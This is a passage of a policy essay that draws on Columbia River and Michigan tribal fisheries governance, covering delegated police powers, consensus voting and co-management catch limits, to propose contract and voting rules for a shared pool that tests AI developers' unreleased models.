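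Tommy Thompson, the Salmon Chief, opposed the committee because he feared it would strengthen the reservation councils at the expense of the people who lived by the river. He gave in when it became clear that the plan would go ahead without him. The committee began in 1935 with twelve members. Nine came from the Warm Springs, Umatilla and Yakama reservations, two from Celilo Village and one from Rock Creek village. The river communities below the falls had no seats of their own. The Nez Perce had none either, because a court had ruled in 1933 that their treaty rights didn't extend that far downriver.

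The committee's 1936 bylaws gave it jurisdiction over fishing along a stretch of the river but didn't mention the Salmon Chief or traditional law. Thompson took part in the committee for twenty years but never grew to like it. The committee struggled to enforce its resolutions or keep the state out, and it had effectively disbanded by the time The Dalles Dam flooded the falls in 1957.

Fisher describes hostile state officials and tension between the members as well as the government's pressure, so that pressure alone doesn't explain the failure, and the dam would have ended the committee's work anyway. The trouble with Thompson is more instructive. He already regulated fishing at the falls, and he never agreed to pass any of his authority to the committee. The bylaws claimed jurisdiction that he and many of the river people hadn't delegated. If a government pressed developers into a pool,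 a similar problem could arise inside each company. A chief executive might sign the agreement while the team that controlled access to the models regarded the pool's testers as intruders.

### Rules and the power to enforce them

The Celilo committee could pass resolutions but struggled to make fishers obey them. The Yakama faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when their tribal council set seasons and gear limits for members fishing off the reservation but allowed arrests only on the reservation. In 1967 tribal officers cited Alvin Settler, a Yakama member, for using a gillnet on the Columbia during a closed season, but had to wait until he was on the reservation to arrest him. In 1968 the council changed the rule to allow arrests off the reservation. Wardens then arrested Mary Settler at a traditional fishing place about 56 miles outside the reservation and seized her gear.

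Both Settlers challenged their convictions. The trial court accepted that the tribe could make rules for the distant fishing places but held that it couldn't arrest anyone there. It suggested that the tribe could instead withdraw the treaty's protection from offenders or wait to arrest them until they returned to the reservation. On appeal, Judge Jameson (1974), in *Settler v. Lameer*, found both alternatives inadequate. Many members, including the Settlers, lived off the reservation and could avoid arrest by staying away. Withdrawing someone's fishing privileges would achieve little if no officer could stop that person from fishing. He concluded that the power to regulate is "only meaningful when combined with the power to enforce."

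Jameson's ruling allowed tribal officers to make off-reservation arrests only for breaches of tribal fishing rules, only at the usual fishing places, and only when they saw the offence themselves. Washington could also impose reasonable regulations on how they made those arrests. Within those limits, each treaty tribe had a good claim to its own police power and could lend it to someone else.

The four tribes lent the commission their enforcement authority a few years later, though sources disagree about the year, giving dates from 1980 to 1983. Lumley, writing as the commission's executive director, recalled that the tribes didn't want the federal Bureau of Indian Affairs to enforce their rules, and "certainly not the state enforcement agencies." CRITFC gives the practical reason that if the tribes didn't police the river, someone else would, and their members would end up in state and federal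 courts instead of tribal ones.

The officers patrol about 150 miles of river between Bonneville and McNary dams, as well as 31 fishing sites on its banks. CRITFC's *Columbia River Inter-Tribal Police Department* lists the governments that have authorised them: the four tribes, Oregon, some Washington counties and, at the federal level, the Bureau of Indian Affairs. Each authorisation lets an officer do something different:

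- **Each tribe** authorises the officers to enforce its own fishing rules on its own members. The rules differ. For example, the tribes allow different numbers of fishing rods, so an officer may cite one fisher and ignore another who has more lines in the water. CRITFC acknowledges that this can look like favouritism.
- **The Bureau of Indian Affairs** gave the officers responsibility for federal law at the fishing sites in 2010, according to CRITFC's *Institutional Recommendation 11*. Before that, Lumley writes, federal police had to come from Seattle.
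- **Oregon and the counties** let them enforce state law. As Berger points out, this allows them to arrest people who aren't Native American and would otherwise be outside tribal jurisdiction.

The officers' authority in Oregon was once much less secure because it relied on agreements with individual sheriffs, and the commission worked in seven Oregon counties. CRITFC's *Statement of the Columbia River Inter-tribal Fish Commission* (2015) describes how hard it was to maintain these agreements "in shifting political climates." The Oregon Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill 412* (2011) replaced them with a single grant of state power, subject to conditions. A tribal government had to submit a resolution, bind itself to an approved plan on the use of deadly force, and keep records of how its officers used the authority. The arrangement was temporary at first, and in 2015 the commission asked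 the legislature to make it permanent. A trial period with an expiry date is a sensible way to lend a power to a body that hasn't used it before.

The policing's benefit to the fish is harder to judge. The Harvard Project credits the department with more consistent enforcement on a river where tribal, state and federal agencies used to fight over jurisdiction. But independent scientists who reviewed part of the programme in 2019 concluded that they couldn't assess its effect on conservation. In their review, published in the Columbia Basin Fish and Wildlife Program's *Tribal Conservation Enforcement-Columbia River Inter-tribal Fish Commission (CRITFC)*, they noted that the department reported patrols, seizures and arrests without estimating how many more fish survived.

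### The Yakama take a power back

In September 2005 Jeff Sohappy, a Yakama fisher, pulled a 150-foot net full of dead fish out of the river at his fishing site. He said someone else had put it there illegally. The commission's police cited him for wasting fish and sent him to a state court in Oregon, although cases against tribal members normally went to tribal court and he said he had been fishing on the Washington side. He complained that the officers were "exercising authority that was never delegated to them," according to The Spokesman-Review's *Yakamas withdraw from tribal fish agency*.

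On 13 March 2006, HeraldNet published an Associated Press report, *Yakama Nation leaves tribal fish commission*, that the tribe had left and revoked the commission's jurisdiction over Yakama members. "We have our own enforcement," the tribal chairman, Louis Cloud, had told a local newspaper. "We don't need Inter-Tribal." A commission spokesman said it had received no notice of any such decision.

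The first report was partly wrong. By 17 March, *Yakama Nation still part of tribal fish commission* (2006) was reporting that the tribe remained a member and had revoked only the commission's authority over its people. The tribe could do this quickly because it had kept its own police.

The revocation may not have solved Sohappy's problem, because the officers also had authority from Oregon and Washington. If the one who cited him was using state authority, which would explain the state court, the Yakama couldn't cancel it, since a tribe could revoke only the authority it had granted. The states' own officers could also still cite tribal fishers. KGW's *WA high court upholds tribal fishing rights* reports that Washington's wildlife authorities cited a Yakama fisher in 2008 for catching undersized fish at a site reserved for treaty fishing, and that the state's highest court later ruled they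 had no right to issue the citation.

There seems to be no public account of how the dispute ended, but later documents narrow down the date. Fidelia Andy, a member of the Yakama tribal council, was chairing the commission by August 2007 and testified to Congress that month for both bodies (Andy, 2007, *The Endangered Salmon Predation Prevention Act (HR 1769)*). In December 2010, scientists reviewing the police programme wrote that its officers had primary enforcement authority over "all treaty tribal fisheries," although they were summarising the commission's own proposal. The commission's 2015 statement to Oregon's senators lists the Yakama among the tribes that had made it responsible for enforcement. The tribe had therefore restored the commission's enforcement power by 2015, and probably by the end of 2010.

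The Yakama Nation has also kept its own force. CBFish lists contracts for its conservation policing since 2021, the latest worth about $351,000 for the year from September 2026. The tribe had once declared that it didn't need the shared police, but in 2025 Takala asked for $1.75 million to fund them. He was testifying as the commission's chair, and he also chaired the Yakama council's Law and Order Committee.

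### What a developer could hand over

A developer could delegate four powers to a pool by contract. The division below is a suggestion, since no such contract seems to exist.

| Power | What the developer would authorise | What it would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Run tests | The pool's staff use an unreleased model for a stated time, with stated tools and access | Training, and the choice of how to fix any problem |
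| Keep records | The pool stores results and test logs for a set number of years | Ownership of the model and of any secrets in the logs |
| Publish | The pool releases results in an agreed form without asking again | A short period to remove secrets and add a reply |
| Delay a release | The developer waits a fixed number of days after getting the report | The final decision |

Running tests should be the easiest to agree on, because developers already let outside groups do it. They needn't all grant the same access. One might let the pool retrain its model to look for hidden behaviour, while another might let the pool only question its model. This would resemble the tribes' different fishing rules and have the same drawback. The developer that allowed deeper tests would tend to get the worse report, and might reasonably feel singled out.

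If a developer can block each report after reading it, the pool is only a private adviser. To delegate real authority, the developer would have to agree before the test that the pool will publish the report, whatever the result. That is an uncomfortable promise to make about an unfinished model, so a developer might make it for only a year at first, as Oregon did when it lent out its police powers for a trial period.

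A pool with power over release dates would have more authority than the four tribes have given their commission, which can't even set a fishing season. Developers would be very unlikely to let a board of their rivals block a release, and competition law might not allow it. A fixed wait is more realistic. If the developer promised not to release the model for, say, ten working days after receiving the report, the pool would never have to decide whether the model was safe enough. The developer would still make that decision, but with the results and time to consider them.

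The argument in *Settler v. Lameer* applies to all of this. A pool that could not enforce its rules would be left with much the same alternatives that Jameson found inadequate. It could withdraw its endorsement from a developer that broke the rules, which would hurt the developer only if customers or governments cared about the endorsement. Or it could test the model only after its public release, when any damage might already have begun. The pool would also need to confirm that the released model was the one it had tested. A contract could require the developer to submit a digital fingerprint of each version, but someone would have to check that these were genuine.

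### Leaving after a bad result

The hardest case for a pool would be a developer that cuts off access when a test starts to go badly. Suppose one week into a three-week test, the pool's staff find signs that a model can help novices make a biological weapon. The developer says the finding is mistaken, cuts off access and announces that it is leaving the pool.

The Yakama's revocation did less damage to the commission than a developer's withdrawal of permission would do to a testing pool. After the revocation, the commission's officers could still patrol the river and see who was fishing. A pool can examine an unreleased model only through a connection the developer controls, so a developer that withdraws permission also cuts off the pool's access to evidence. Three kinds of contract term could help, and each works best against a different form of evasion.

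**Notice periods** make a member keep its promises for a while after it decides to leave. To see how long the period should be, suppose a developer releases a model every 13 weeks and has each one tested in the three weeks before release. It might leave in a hurry during a test, or it might give notice on the day it releases one model to keep the next one out of the pool.

| Notice required | Developer gives notice one week into a test | Developer gives notice on the day of its previous release |
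|---|---|---|
| None | Pool loses the last two weeks | No test of the next model |
| 4 weeks | Pool can finish | No test of the next model |
| 12 weeks | Pool can finish | Two of the three weeks |
| 13 weeks | Pool can finish | Full test |

A short notice period is enough to stop a developer from leaving in the middle of a test, but the period must last a full release cycle to stop one that plans ahead. The Kuskokwim body lets tribes leave at once, which suits governments that would regulate their own fishers anyway but would suit a testing pool badly. Notice also creates only a legal duty. If a developer cuts off access anyway, the pool can sue, but the model may be on sale long before a court hears the case.

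**Deposits** would penalize developers financially for breaking that duty. Each developer could leave money with a third party and forfeit it for cutting off access during its notice period. The deposit would have to exceed what the developer expected to gain by cutting off access. If ending the test early would save it $50 million in delayed sales, a $10 million deposit wouldn't deter it, but a $60 million deposit might.

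The cost of membership depends on when a developer forfeits the money. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance each year of leaving for some ordinary reason, such as a merger. If it lost $60 million whenever it left, membership would cost it an average of $3 million a year, enough to buy the flaws for a new cybersecurity test. If it lost the money only for breaking its notice period, it could leave properly and pay nothing. The forfeit also faces a legal obstacle, because American courts often refuse to enforce a fixed payment that looks like a punishment instead of a reasonable estimate of the other side's loss. A pool might struggle to show that losing two weeks of testing had cost it $60 million.

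**Access that survives withdrawal** would avoid the need to punish anyone. In its strongest form, the pool would hold a copy of the model in a secure facility until the test was over, so the developer couldn't switch it off. Most developers would probably refuse, because the copy would be one of their most valuable possessions and their rivals would help govern the organisation holding it. A milder version would leave the model on the developer's computers and give a neutral company control of the test connection for three weeks. At a minimum, the pool should keep the records it already has and its permission to publish them. Records from half a test are much less informative than those from a whole one, but in this example they would include the worrying result.

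The pool could also announce every withdrawal, even when it had nothing else to publish. How informative this would be to the public depends on why developers usually leave. Suppose one model in ten has a serious problem, and developers withdraw from 60% of the tests of those models but only 5% of the tests of other models. Out of 1,000 tests, they would withdraw from 60 where the model had a serious problem and 45 where it didn't, so a model withdrawn from testing would have a 57% chance of having one. If developers instead withdrew from 30% of the tests of models without a serious problem, that chance would be only 18%. To make its announcements informative, the pool would have to make innocent withdrawals rare, for example by letting members reschedule a test before it began.

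The most practical combination seems to be a notice period of about 13 weeks, records that survive withdrawal, and a public announcement. A deposit could be added if it were small enough for the courts to accept. A determined developer could still shut the pool out under these terms, but the public would know.

The contract should also let a developer take back one power without leaving. The Yakama took back the police power in 2006, and staying in the commission probably made it easier for them to restore it later. For a pool, the same notice period would have to apply to each power separately. Otherwise a developer could stay in the pool and cancel the permission to publish on the day the results came in.

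## Consensus: one vote each and the freedom to disagree

The four tribes decide by consensus how the commission will use the powers they lend it. In a letter to federal agencies, CRITFC (2018) quoted the rule from the commission's constitution: "All decisions by the Commission shall be by unanimous vote." Each tribe has one vote, so any of them can stop the commission from acting.

Under majority voting, three tribes could commit the commission over the fourth's objection. Under weighted voting, some tribes would have more votes than others, perhaps based on population or financial contributions. If the commissioners voted as individuals, the large Nez Perce delegation would easily outvote the Umatilla's. Under the consensus rule, any tribe can stop the commission from signing an agreement, but the other tribes can still sign one themselves. According to the Harvard Project on American Indian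 Economic Development, tribes that disagree remain free to negotiate with governments and companies on their own terms.

Requiring unanimity makes it harder to act. If each of four members independently supported 90% of proposals, all four would support about 66% of them, while at least three would support about 95%. With thirty members, all thirty would support only about 4%. Real members bargain and amend proposals until everyone can accept them, so fewer fail than these figures suggest, but agreement still gets harder as a group grows.

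### Equal votes for unequal governments

Equal votes suit the four tribes because each has the same kind of authority, whatever its size. Each signed its own treaty, and its right to fish at the usual places doesn't shrink if its population does. If votes followed population, the larger tribes could commit the commission to a position on treaty rights that a smaller tribe's government had rejected. Each tribe also regulates its own fishers, so a majority that outvoted a tribe on fishing rules would still need that tribe to carry them out.

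A position that needed all four votes is also more useful outside the commission. A dam agency that receives one knows that no member tribe opposed it, and will find it harder to play the tribes off against each other. CRITFC itself calls this unified voice "invaluable" in its members' work with other governments. Unanimity is better evidence that the tribes are committed to a position than that the position is correct. The tribes often rely on analysis by the same staff, so their four votes are not independent checks on whether the position is correct.

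The Kuskokwim River Inter-Tribal Fisheries Commission, which is open to every federally recognised tribe along its river, has a softer rule. Its commissioners seek consensus first. If they can't reach it, a majority of those present decides, unless the commission has chosen another process. A majority of the members is a quorum, so if thirty tribes belonged, a meeting of sixteen could settle a question by nine votes to seven. This lets a large commission make decisions without full agreement, and a tribe that dislikes the result can leave. But an outsider who knew only the voting rule couldn't tell whether every tribe had supported a position or fewer than a third had.

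### The 2008 Fish Accords

A dispute over federal dams severely tested the consensus rule on the Columbia. In 2005 a court found fault with the government's assessment of how the dams affected protected salmon, and ordered federal agencies to work with the states and tribes on a new plan. According to Bonneville Power Administration's *Administrator’s Record of Decision 2008 Columbia Basin Fish Accords* (2008), all four tribes and the commission then negotiated together with the Army Corps of Engineers, the Bureau of Reclamation and Bonneville, which sells the dams' electricity.

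On 2 May 2008 the Umatilla, Warm Springs and Yakama signed an agreement with the agencies, which the commission joined as a separate party. Bonneville committed about $648 million to these four parties over ten years, with $516 million for expenses and $132 million for capital projects. Parallel agreements with the Colville tribes, Idaho and Montana brought its total to $933 million. The $900 million figure in CRITFC's *Columbia Basin Fish Accords* therefore covers more than the commission and its members.

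In return, the three tribes and the commission made several promises, which Bonneville Power Administration's *2008 Columbia Basin Fish Accords Memorandum of Agreement* (2008) sets out in detail. Most of them ran until 30 September 2018:

- **Lawsuits.** They would not "initiate, join in, or support in any manner" suits under four federal laws, including the Endangered Species Act, against the new dam plans or the effects on fish and water quality that the plans addressed.
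- **Dam removal.** They would not advocate breaching the dams, which means opening them so that the river can flow through. If a June 2015 review found that the Snake River runs weren't improving, and the tribes' own analysis showed a need for further action, they could call for steps towards breaching the Snake River dams after 2017.
- **Public support.** They would affirm that the federal and tribal measures together were adequate. They also accepted the hatchery commitments as adequate for 30 years, with some exceptions.

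The parties also recorded that no tribe was giving up its long-standing position on breaching. The Nez Perce still refused to sign because they wanted the four dams on the lower Snake River removed. Their chairman, Samuel Penney, said the dams had "a significant impact on the fish and on our people" (HeraldNet, *Tribes, Bonneville Power Administration agree on fish protection*, 2008). The tribe continued its lawsuit alongside environmental groups (*Columbia River tribes reach salmon agreement*).

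Up to this point, the freedom to disagree worked as it should. Three tribes judged that guaranteed money for fish was worth ten years of silence about the dams, and one disagreed. Each acted on its own view without needing the others' permission.

### How the commission signed without the Nez Perce

The commission's own signature is harder to explain, since the Nez Perce could have blocked it. They presumably let the commission sign while staying out themselves. There seems to be no public record of the vote, but the signature page shows that Rebecca A. Miles signed on 9 May, a week after everyone else, apparently on behalf of the commission's secretary, Gary Green. The U.S. Department of the Interior had identified a Rebecca Miles as chair of the Nez Perce Tribal Executive Committee, and The Spokesman-Review gave the chairwoman's name with the same middle initial. If this was the same person,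 a leader of the tribe that rejected the agreement signed it for the commission.

In 2018 the agencies and their partners extended the Accords for four years. *BPA Commits $420 Million To Columbia Fish Accord Extensions* (Harrison, 2018) put the cost at about $420 million. In letters to the agencies, the commission said that the Nez Perce were not a party and did not share some of the positions in the agreement. It also explained how it interpreted three provisions, so that it could sign while meeting its responsibility to all four tribes.

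Two years later, CRITFC (2020) said more broadly that the Accords did not represent "the views or policies or legal positions" of the Nez Perce. It attached the tribe's letter declining a separate agreement with the agencies. The Nez Perce wrote that restoring the lower Snake was the cornerstone of rebuilding the runs, and that litigation often "plays a constructive role" in reaching solutions.

The commission had found a way for a member to record its dissent and still let the commission act. This kept the rule of unanimity but gave up part of its value, because the agencies could no longer assume that whatever the commission signed had the support of all four tribes.

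The shared staff were a more serious problem. The commission's promises in 2008 also bound its staff, and Bonneville had wanted this to be explicit. Read literally, those promises prevented the commission's biologists from helping the Nez Perce, who had an equal say in governing the commission, with the tribe's lawsuit over the dams. Yet CRITFC (2023) maintained that the Accords had never stopped it from giving technical support to any member tribe, even for litigation. That is hard to reconcile with a promise not to support such suits "in any manner," and it isn't clear how much help the Nez Perce received. The founders of a pool should agree in advance that a deal between some members and a government can't deprive another member of the shared testers.

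The tribes still worked together after the split. In December 2023 all four were on the same side of an agreement with the federal government, based on a plan they had developed with Oregon and Washington. CRITFC lists leaders of all four among the speakers at the signing ceremony. Daily Fly's *Nez Perce Tribe Condemns President Trump’s Withdrawal from Columbia Basin Agreement* reports that President Trump later withdrew from the agreement, but the Nez Perce Tribe said the plan was still the four tribes' shared vision.

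### A tribe that refused in Michigan

In Michigan, a tribe that refused an agreement had to follow it anyway. The Chippewa Ottawa Resource Authority brings together five tribes with Great Lakes fishing rights under an 1836 treaty. Each tribe has two seats on its governing body, according to the Tip of the Mitt Watershed Council. The Authority's Great Lakes committee can apparently act against a member's wishes. Little Traverse Bay Bands of Odawa Indians' *Post Constitution Resolutions* (2024) includes a resolution to open a formal dispute over the committee's March 2015 decision to restrict the tribe's fishing.

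A larger dispute concerned the fishing decree, a court order that divides the fishery between the tribes and the state and sets rules for managing it. All five tribes, Michigan and the federal government had agreed to the 2000 version. They began negotiating its successor in 2019, and in December 2022 every party except the Sault Ste. Marie Tribe submitted a proposal to the court. The Sault Tribe, the largest in the state, argued that a sovereign nation couldn't be forced to follow rules made without its consent (Michigan Public, *Sault tribe challenges Michigan fishing deal, chides ‘preposterous’ rules*, 2024). It also complained that it had effectively been shut out of the negotiations (Interlochen Public Radio, 2025).

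The Sault Tribe filed 139 objections. In August 2023 Judge Paul Maloney overruled them all and put the decree into effect for 24 years, binding the tribe along with everyone else. He relied on the court's continuing authority to protect the treaty rights and the fish (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, *Opinion Regarding the Approval of the 2023 Great Lakes Fishing Decree*, 2023). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit upheld his decision in March 2025 in *United States v. Michigan*. Judge Julia Smith Gibbons accepted that this was not a consent decree but held that the court didn't need everyone's consent. She wrote that the Sault Tribe's reading of the earlier rulings would let any objector "unilaterally derail an otherwise fair and equitable proposal." The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2026 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Treaty Fishing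 Rights for Tribal Members in Michigan Affirmed*, 2026).

The Sault Tribe had once taken the opposite view. In 1985 the Bay Mills Indian Community, another of the five tribes, withdrew its consent to an earlier decree a month after the court entered it. The Sault Tribe urged the court to adopt the decree "notwithstanding the lack of consent," and the court did. Developers' opinions of a veto would probably also depend on who was about to use it.

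A court, not the Authority, overruled the Sault Tribe on the decree, and leaving the Authority wouldn't have released the tribe from the court's order. The two cases also differ in how much the other parties needed the objector. The three Columbia tribes could carry out their projects without the Nez Perce. The Michigan decree set rules for fish that all five tribes caught, so a large tribe fishing under its own rules could have taken what the others had agreed to leave. A group can easily tolerate dissent when the rest can go ahead without the dissenter. Otherwise, someone has to be able to settle the matter, and rival developers have no court that has supervised their dealings for fifty years.

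### Voting rules for a pool

Under a unanimity rule, a member that likes what happens when members don't agree can get it by voting no. A pool's founders would therefore have to choose the default for each kind of decision as carefully as they choose the voting rule. One possible set of rules for four developers follows.

| Decision | Rule | If the members can't agree |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Unanimous agreement on a formula lasting several years | The existing formula continues |
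| Test methods | Consensus if possible, otherwise three votes out of four | The existing methods continue |
| Admission | No vote: an outside reviewer applies published criteria | An applicant that meets the criteria joins |
| Public positions | Unanimous agreement | Each member speaks for itself |
| Finding on one member's model | No vote: the staff decide | The pool publishes the finding |

**Budget.** Unanimity seems reasonable here because every member has to pay. But if members voted each year and a deadlock left the budget unchanged, a developer that wanted weaker testing could block every increase. If benchmarking costs tripled each year, the low end of the estimate mentioned earlier, a frozen budget would buy a third as much benchmarking after one year and a ninth as much after two. A formula would avoid this by raising fees automatically, perhaps in line with the cost of a standard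 test. The Fish Accords did this on a small scale, adding 2.5% a year for inflation from 2010.

A developer that paid more under the formula might ask for more votes. If votes followed fees, two developers that together paid 60% of the budget could control the pool, and the other two would have little reason to stay. Giving larger contributors more testing time would be better.

The developers need to use the same tests if their results are to be comparable. A developer may know before anyone else which tests its next model is likely to fail, and if the choice of tests had to be unanimous, it could block those tests. Under majority voting, three developers could pick a test that they expected to embarrass the fourth. The Kuskokwim approach of seeking consensus before voting is a sensible compromise, especially if the pool fixes its methods several months before using them, when nobody can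 be sure whose model will do badly. An outvoted developer could still refuse a test, as the Nez Perce refused the Accords, but the pool should then list the test as refused.

Members of a testing pool would have a commercial reason to keep out new rivals. The fish commission avoids this problem because treaties determine its membership. A pool could publish its admission criteria and let someone outside the member companies apply them. But admitting more members would make unanimity harder to reach on everything else. If eight members each independently supported 90% of proposals, all eight would agree on only about 43%.

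Unanimity works best for **public positions**. A pool that can't agree on a proposed law loses little by staying silent, and its members can still lobby separately. Legislators would also have reason to notice when four competitors agreed. Unanimous statements might be bland, but letting the pool speak for only some of its members would create the confusion that the commission had to clear up by letter. If three developers want to support a law that the fourth opposes, they can sign as individual companies without using the pool's name.

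Requiring unanimity to publish a finding on one member's model would defeat the purpose of testing, because the developer with the bad result could vote against publication. Governments had this problem in trade disputes under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, where a panel's report took effect only by consensus, so the country that lost could block it. The World Trade Organization reversed the rule in 1995. Its members adopt a report unless they all agree to reject it or one of the parties appeals.

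The new rule had a weak point, because appointing appeal judges still required consensus. The United States blocked new appointments, and by December 2019 there were too few judges left to hear appeals. A losing country could then stall a report by appealing to a body that couldn't hear the case. A pool could make the same mistake if it let staff decide on findings but gave every developer a veto over hiring senior staff.

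Majority voting wouldn't solve the problem either. The other three developers might gain customers from a damaging report, or go easy on a rival because their own models would be tested next. It would be safer for the board to approve the methods and the form of the report before a test, but not vote on the result. The developer could correct factual errors and publish a reply, but the staff would decide what they had found.

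### Would the leading developers join without a veto?

One objection is that the developers with the most advanced models would refuse to join on these terms. They have the strongest in-house teams, so they need a pool least, and a bad report could hurt them more than it would a smaller company. The tribes were protected by unanimity when they joined the commission, and it seems unrealistic to expect commercial rivals to accept less protection. A pool without the leading developers would also miss the models that most need testing.

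This is a serious objection, but it applies more to some decisions than to others. A developer has good reason to fear that its rivals will commit it to a policy, raise its fees or give the pool new powers over it. It could keep a veto over these decisions, which would give it much the same protection each tribe has. A finding about its model is different because it doesn't commit the developer to anything. Taking findings away from the board should also reduce the fear of hostile rivals, who would have no vote on the report.

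Developers have also accepted some unflattering publicity from outside testers. OpenAI, for example, publicised METR's lower estimate for GPT-5.4. But this is only weak evidence that developers would give up a veto, because each can still refuse the next test.

How much a veto would matter depends on what the pool is for. Suppose four developers each release four models a year, one model in ten has a serious problem, and the pool finds every problem in the models it tests. Suppose also that all four would join if they had a veto over findings, and would always use it to block bad news, but only two would join without one. Over five years the results would be:

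| | Four members, with a veto | Two members, without a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 80 | 40 |
| Serious problems the developers learn about | 8 | 4 |
| Serious problems the public learns about | 0 | 4 |

The larger pool is better if the main aim is to help developers fix their models, even with the veto, but the smaller one is better if customers and governments are supposed to rely on the results. The larger pool could recover some of its public value by announcing each test when it began. The public would then see 72 reports and 8 unexplained gaps, though it couldn't be sure that every gap meant a serious problem.

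A veto that expires might persuade more developers to join. Security researchers commonly give a software company a fixed period, often 90 days, to fix a flaw before they publish it. A pool could likewise let a developer delay a report but not cancel it. Ninety days would be too long for a developer that released a model every 13 weeks, because the report would come out just as the next model replaced the one it described. Two or three weeks would give the developer some time to repair a safeguard, and customers would still get the report while they were using the model.

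## Co-management: joint estimates and limits agreed in advance

The four tribes can settle their own position by consensus, but they share the river with three states and the federal government, none of which has a vote in the commission. To divide the catch, all these governments need to work from the same estimate of how many fish are coming. The *2018-2027 United States v. Oregon Management Agreement* (2018) sets out how they do it. Its parties are the four tribes, Washington, Oregon, Idaho and the United States, plus the Shoshone-Bannock Tribes, who joined only the part on procedure. They filed it in *U.S. v. Oregon*, the case Judge Belloni had kept open, so that it would bind them as a court order.

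The tribes maintain that governments can limit treaty fishing only as far as conservation makes necessary. The states disagree, and the parties never settled the dispute. The agreement mentions it in two sentences and provides that its catch limits set no precedent, so each side could accept the limits without conceding its legal position. Rival developers might need to do the same, since they could agree on how to measure a model but disagree about how worried to be.

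### One estimate for everyone

The estimates come from a Technical Advisory Committee of fisheries scientists. The three states, three federal agencies and five tribes appoint its members, and the commission has no seat of its own.

Each party must give the others the data, forecasts, models and methods it uses to set its policy, from before a fishery opens until the final count. The tribes' biologists can therefore ask for the model behind a state's forecast and run it themselves.

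If the scientists can't agree, their chair invites a technical adviser appointed by the court, who leads the discussion but can't decide the question. If they still disagree, each party can write a paper explaining its position. The chair sends the papers to a Policy Committee, on which every party has a policy representative and a lawyer. A party that is still dissatisfied can go to the judge. The parties expect the judge to consider only the written material that the Policy Committee saw, unless a party has a good reason for not producing new material earlier. This discourages parties from saving their best evidence for court. In an emergency a party can go straight to the judge, but it has to prove the emergency exists.

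### The sockeye run of 2026

Once there is an estimate, the parties look up the permitted catch in a schedule they agreed to in 2018. In treaty fishing for sockeye, the tribes may take 5% of a run below 50,000 fish and 7% of a larger run. If the run exceeds 75,000, any party can propose a higher rate, subject to a new federal review of the effect on protected fish. Non-treaty fishers may kill no more than 1% of the protected Snake River sockeye, which swim among the others.

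Managers expected about 275,000 sockeye in 2026, but by 9 July the forecast had fallen below 80,000 (Flatt 2026, *Fewer sockeye are returning to the Upper Columbia*). The schedule sets the following limits for these two figures, leaving aside any higher rate the parties may have negotiated for the large run they expected.

| | Preseason forecast | Forecast in early July | If the run had fallen below 50,000 |
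|---|---|---|---|
| Run size | 275,000 | under 80,000 | under 50,000 |
| Treaty rate | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| Treaty limit | 19,250 fish | under 5,600 fish | under 2,500 fish |

In mid-June, Washington and Oregon cut their sockeye seasons because early returns were so poor, according to the Washington Department of Fish and Wildlife's *Low sockeye salmon returns prompt Columbia River fishery changes* (2026). Oregon moved its opening day from 23 June to 27 June at the earliest (Oregon Department of Fish and Wildlife, *Columbia River sockeye season opener delayed until June 27*, 2026). Washington had opened one stretch of the river on 16 June and closed it four days later. Another season, due to start upstream on 1 July, didn't open.

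Nobody knew why the run had failed. Chad Jackson, a Washington state biologist, told Flatt that something seemed to have gone wrong in fresh water. One possibility was that too many adults had survived to spawn in Lake Wenatchee in 2022, leaving their young to compete for food. The managers didn't need to know the cause before they closed the season, because the limits depend on the number of fish.

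### When a weak stock sets the rate

The schedule for spring Chinook changes the rate in smaller steps and also protects the weakest fish in the run. These are four of its rows:

| Total run, at least | Wild Snake River fish, at least | Treaty rate | Non-treaty rate on wild fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82,000 | 8,200 | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| 109,000 | 10,900 | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| 141,000 | 14,100 | 9.1% | 1.9% |
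| 217,000 | 21,700 | 10.0% | 2.0% |

The Oregon and Washington Departments of Fish and Wildlife's *Joint Staff Report* (2026) gives a forecast of 147,300 spring Chinook, which by itself would allow a treaty harvest rate of 9.1%. But only 12,500 of those, or 8.5%, were expected to be wild fish from the Snake River. Under a footnote in the agreement, managers must use the wild count instead whenever that share is below 10%. This moved the limits up one row in the table, to 8.3% for the tribes and 1.7% for non-tribal fisheries.

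Forecasts are often wrong, so the agreement requires the states to plan the early season as if the run will be at least 30% smaller than expected. In 2026 that meant planning for 103,110 fish, of which the tribes were allowed to catch 8.3%, or 8,558. Non-treaty fishers may kill no more of these fish than the tribes are allowed to catch, so 8,558 was also their limit until the committee's first update. If the update had confirmed the forecast, the limit would have risen to about 12,200. Non-treaty fishers can reach their limit while killing a much smaller share of the wild fish, because anglers keep only hatchery salmon and release the wild ones.

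The agreement also requires the states to plan the next season with a safety margin above 30% if the non-treaty catch exceeds its limit by more than 5% or 1,000 fish, whichever is greater. It entitles the tribes to 10,000 spring and summer Chinook a year for ceremonies and subsistence, and if they catch fewer in the main river, hatcheries make up the difference. A strict limit is easier to accept when a party knows a bad year won't leave it with nothing.

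A 30% margin would have cut the sockeye forecast from 275,000 to 192,500, still more than twice the actual run, so the plans would have failed anyway. When a forecast is that inaccurate, frequent updates matter more than the margin.

When catch limits rise in steps, one more fish in the estimated run can raise them by hundreds, which gives both sides a reason to argue over tiny differences in the estimate. Summer Chinook is the clearest example. When the estimated run reaches 16,000, the treaty rate jumps from 5% to 10%, and the non-treaty limit rises from under 200 fish to 800. The agreement's figures show 14,050 fish getting past the nets from a run of 15,000, but only 13,600 from a run of 16,000. For runs between 36,250 and 50,000, the agreement instead uses a formula that gives each side half of whatever exceeds 29,000, so an extra fish in the estimate adds only half a fish to each side's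 limit.

### Why the 1977 plan failed

The five-year plan of February 1977 also had a formula for sharing the catch, but it failed because of gaps on ocean fishing and the replacement of lost runs.

Ocean fleets reach the salmon first. In the earlier example, the surplus was 40,000 fish, and the treaty half was 20,000. If ocean fleets take 30,000 before the fish enter the river, only 10,000 of the surplus are left. A plan that divides only the fish in the river would give the tribes 5,000. If the ocean catch counts against the non-treaty half, the fleets have already taken more than their share, and the tribes can have all 10,000 remaining fish.

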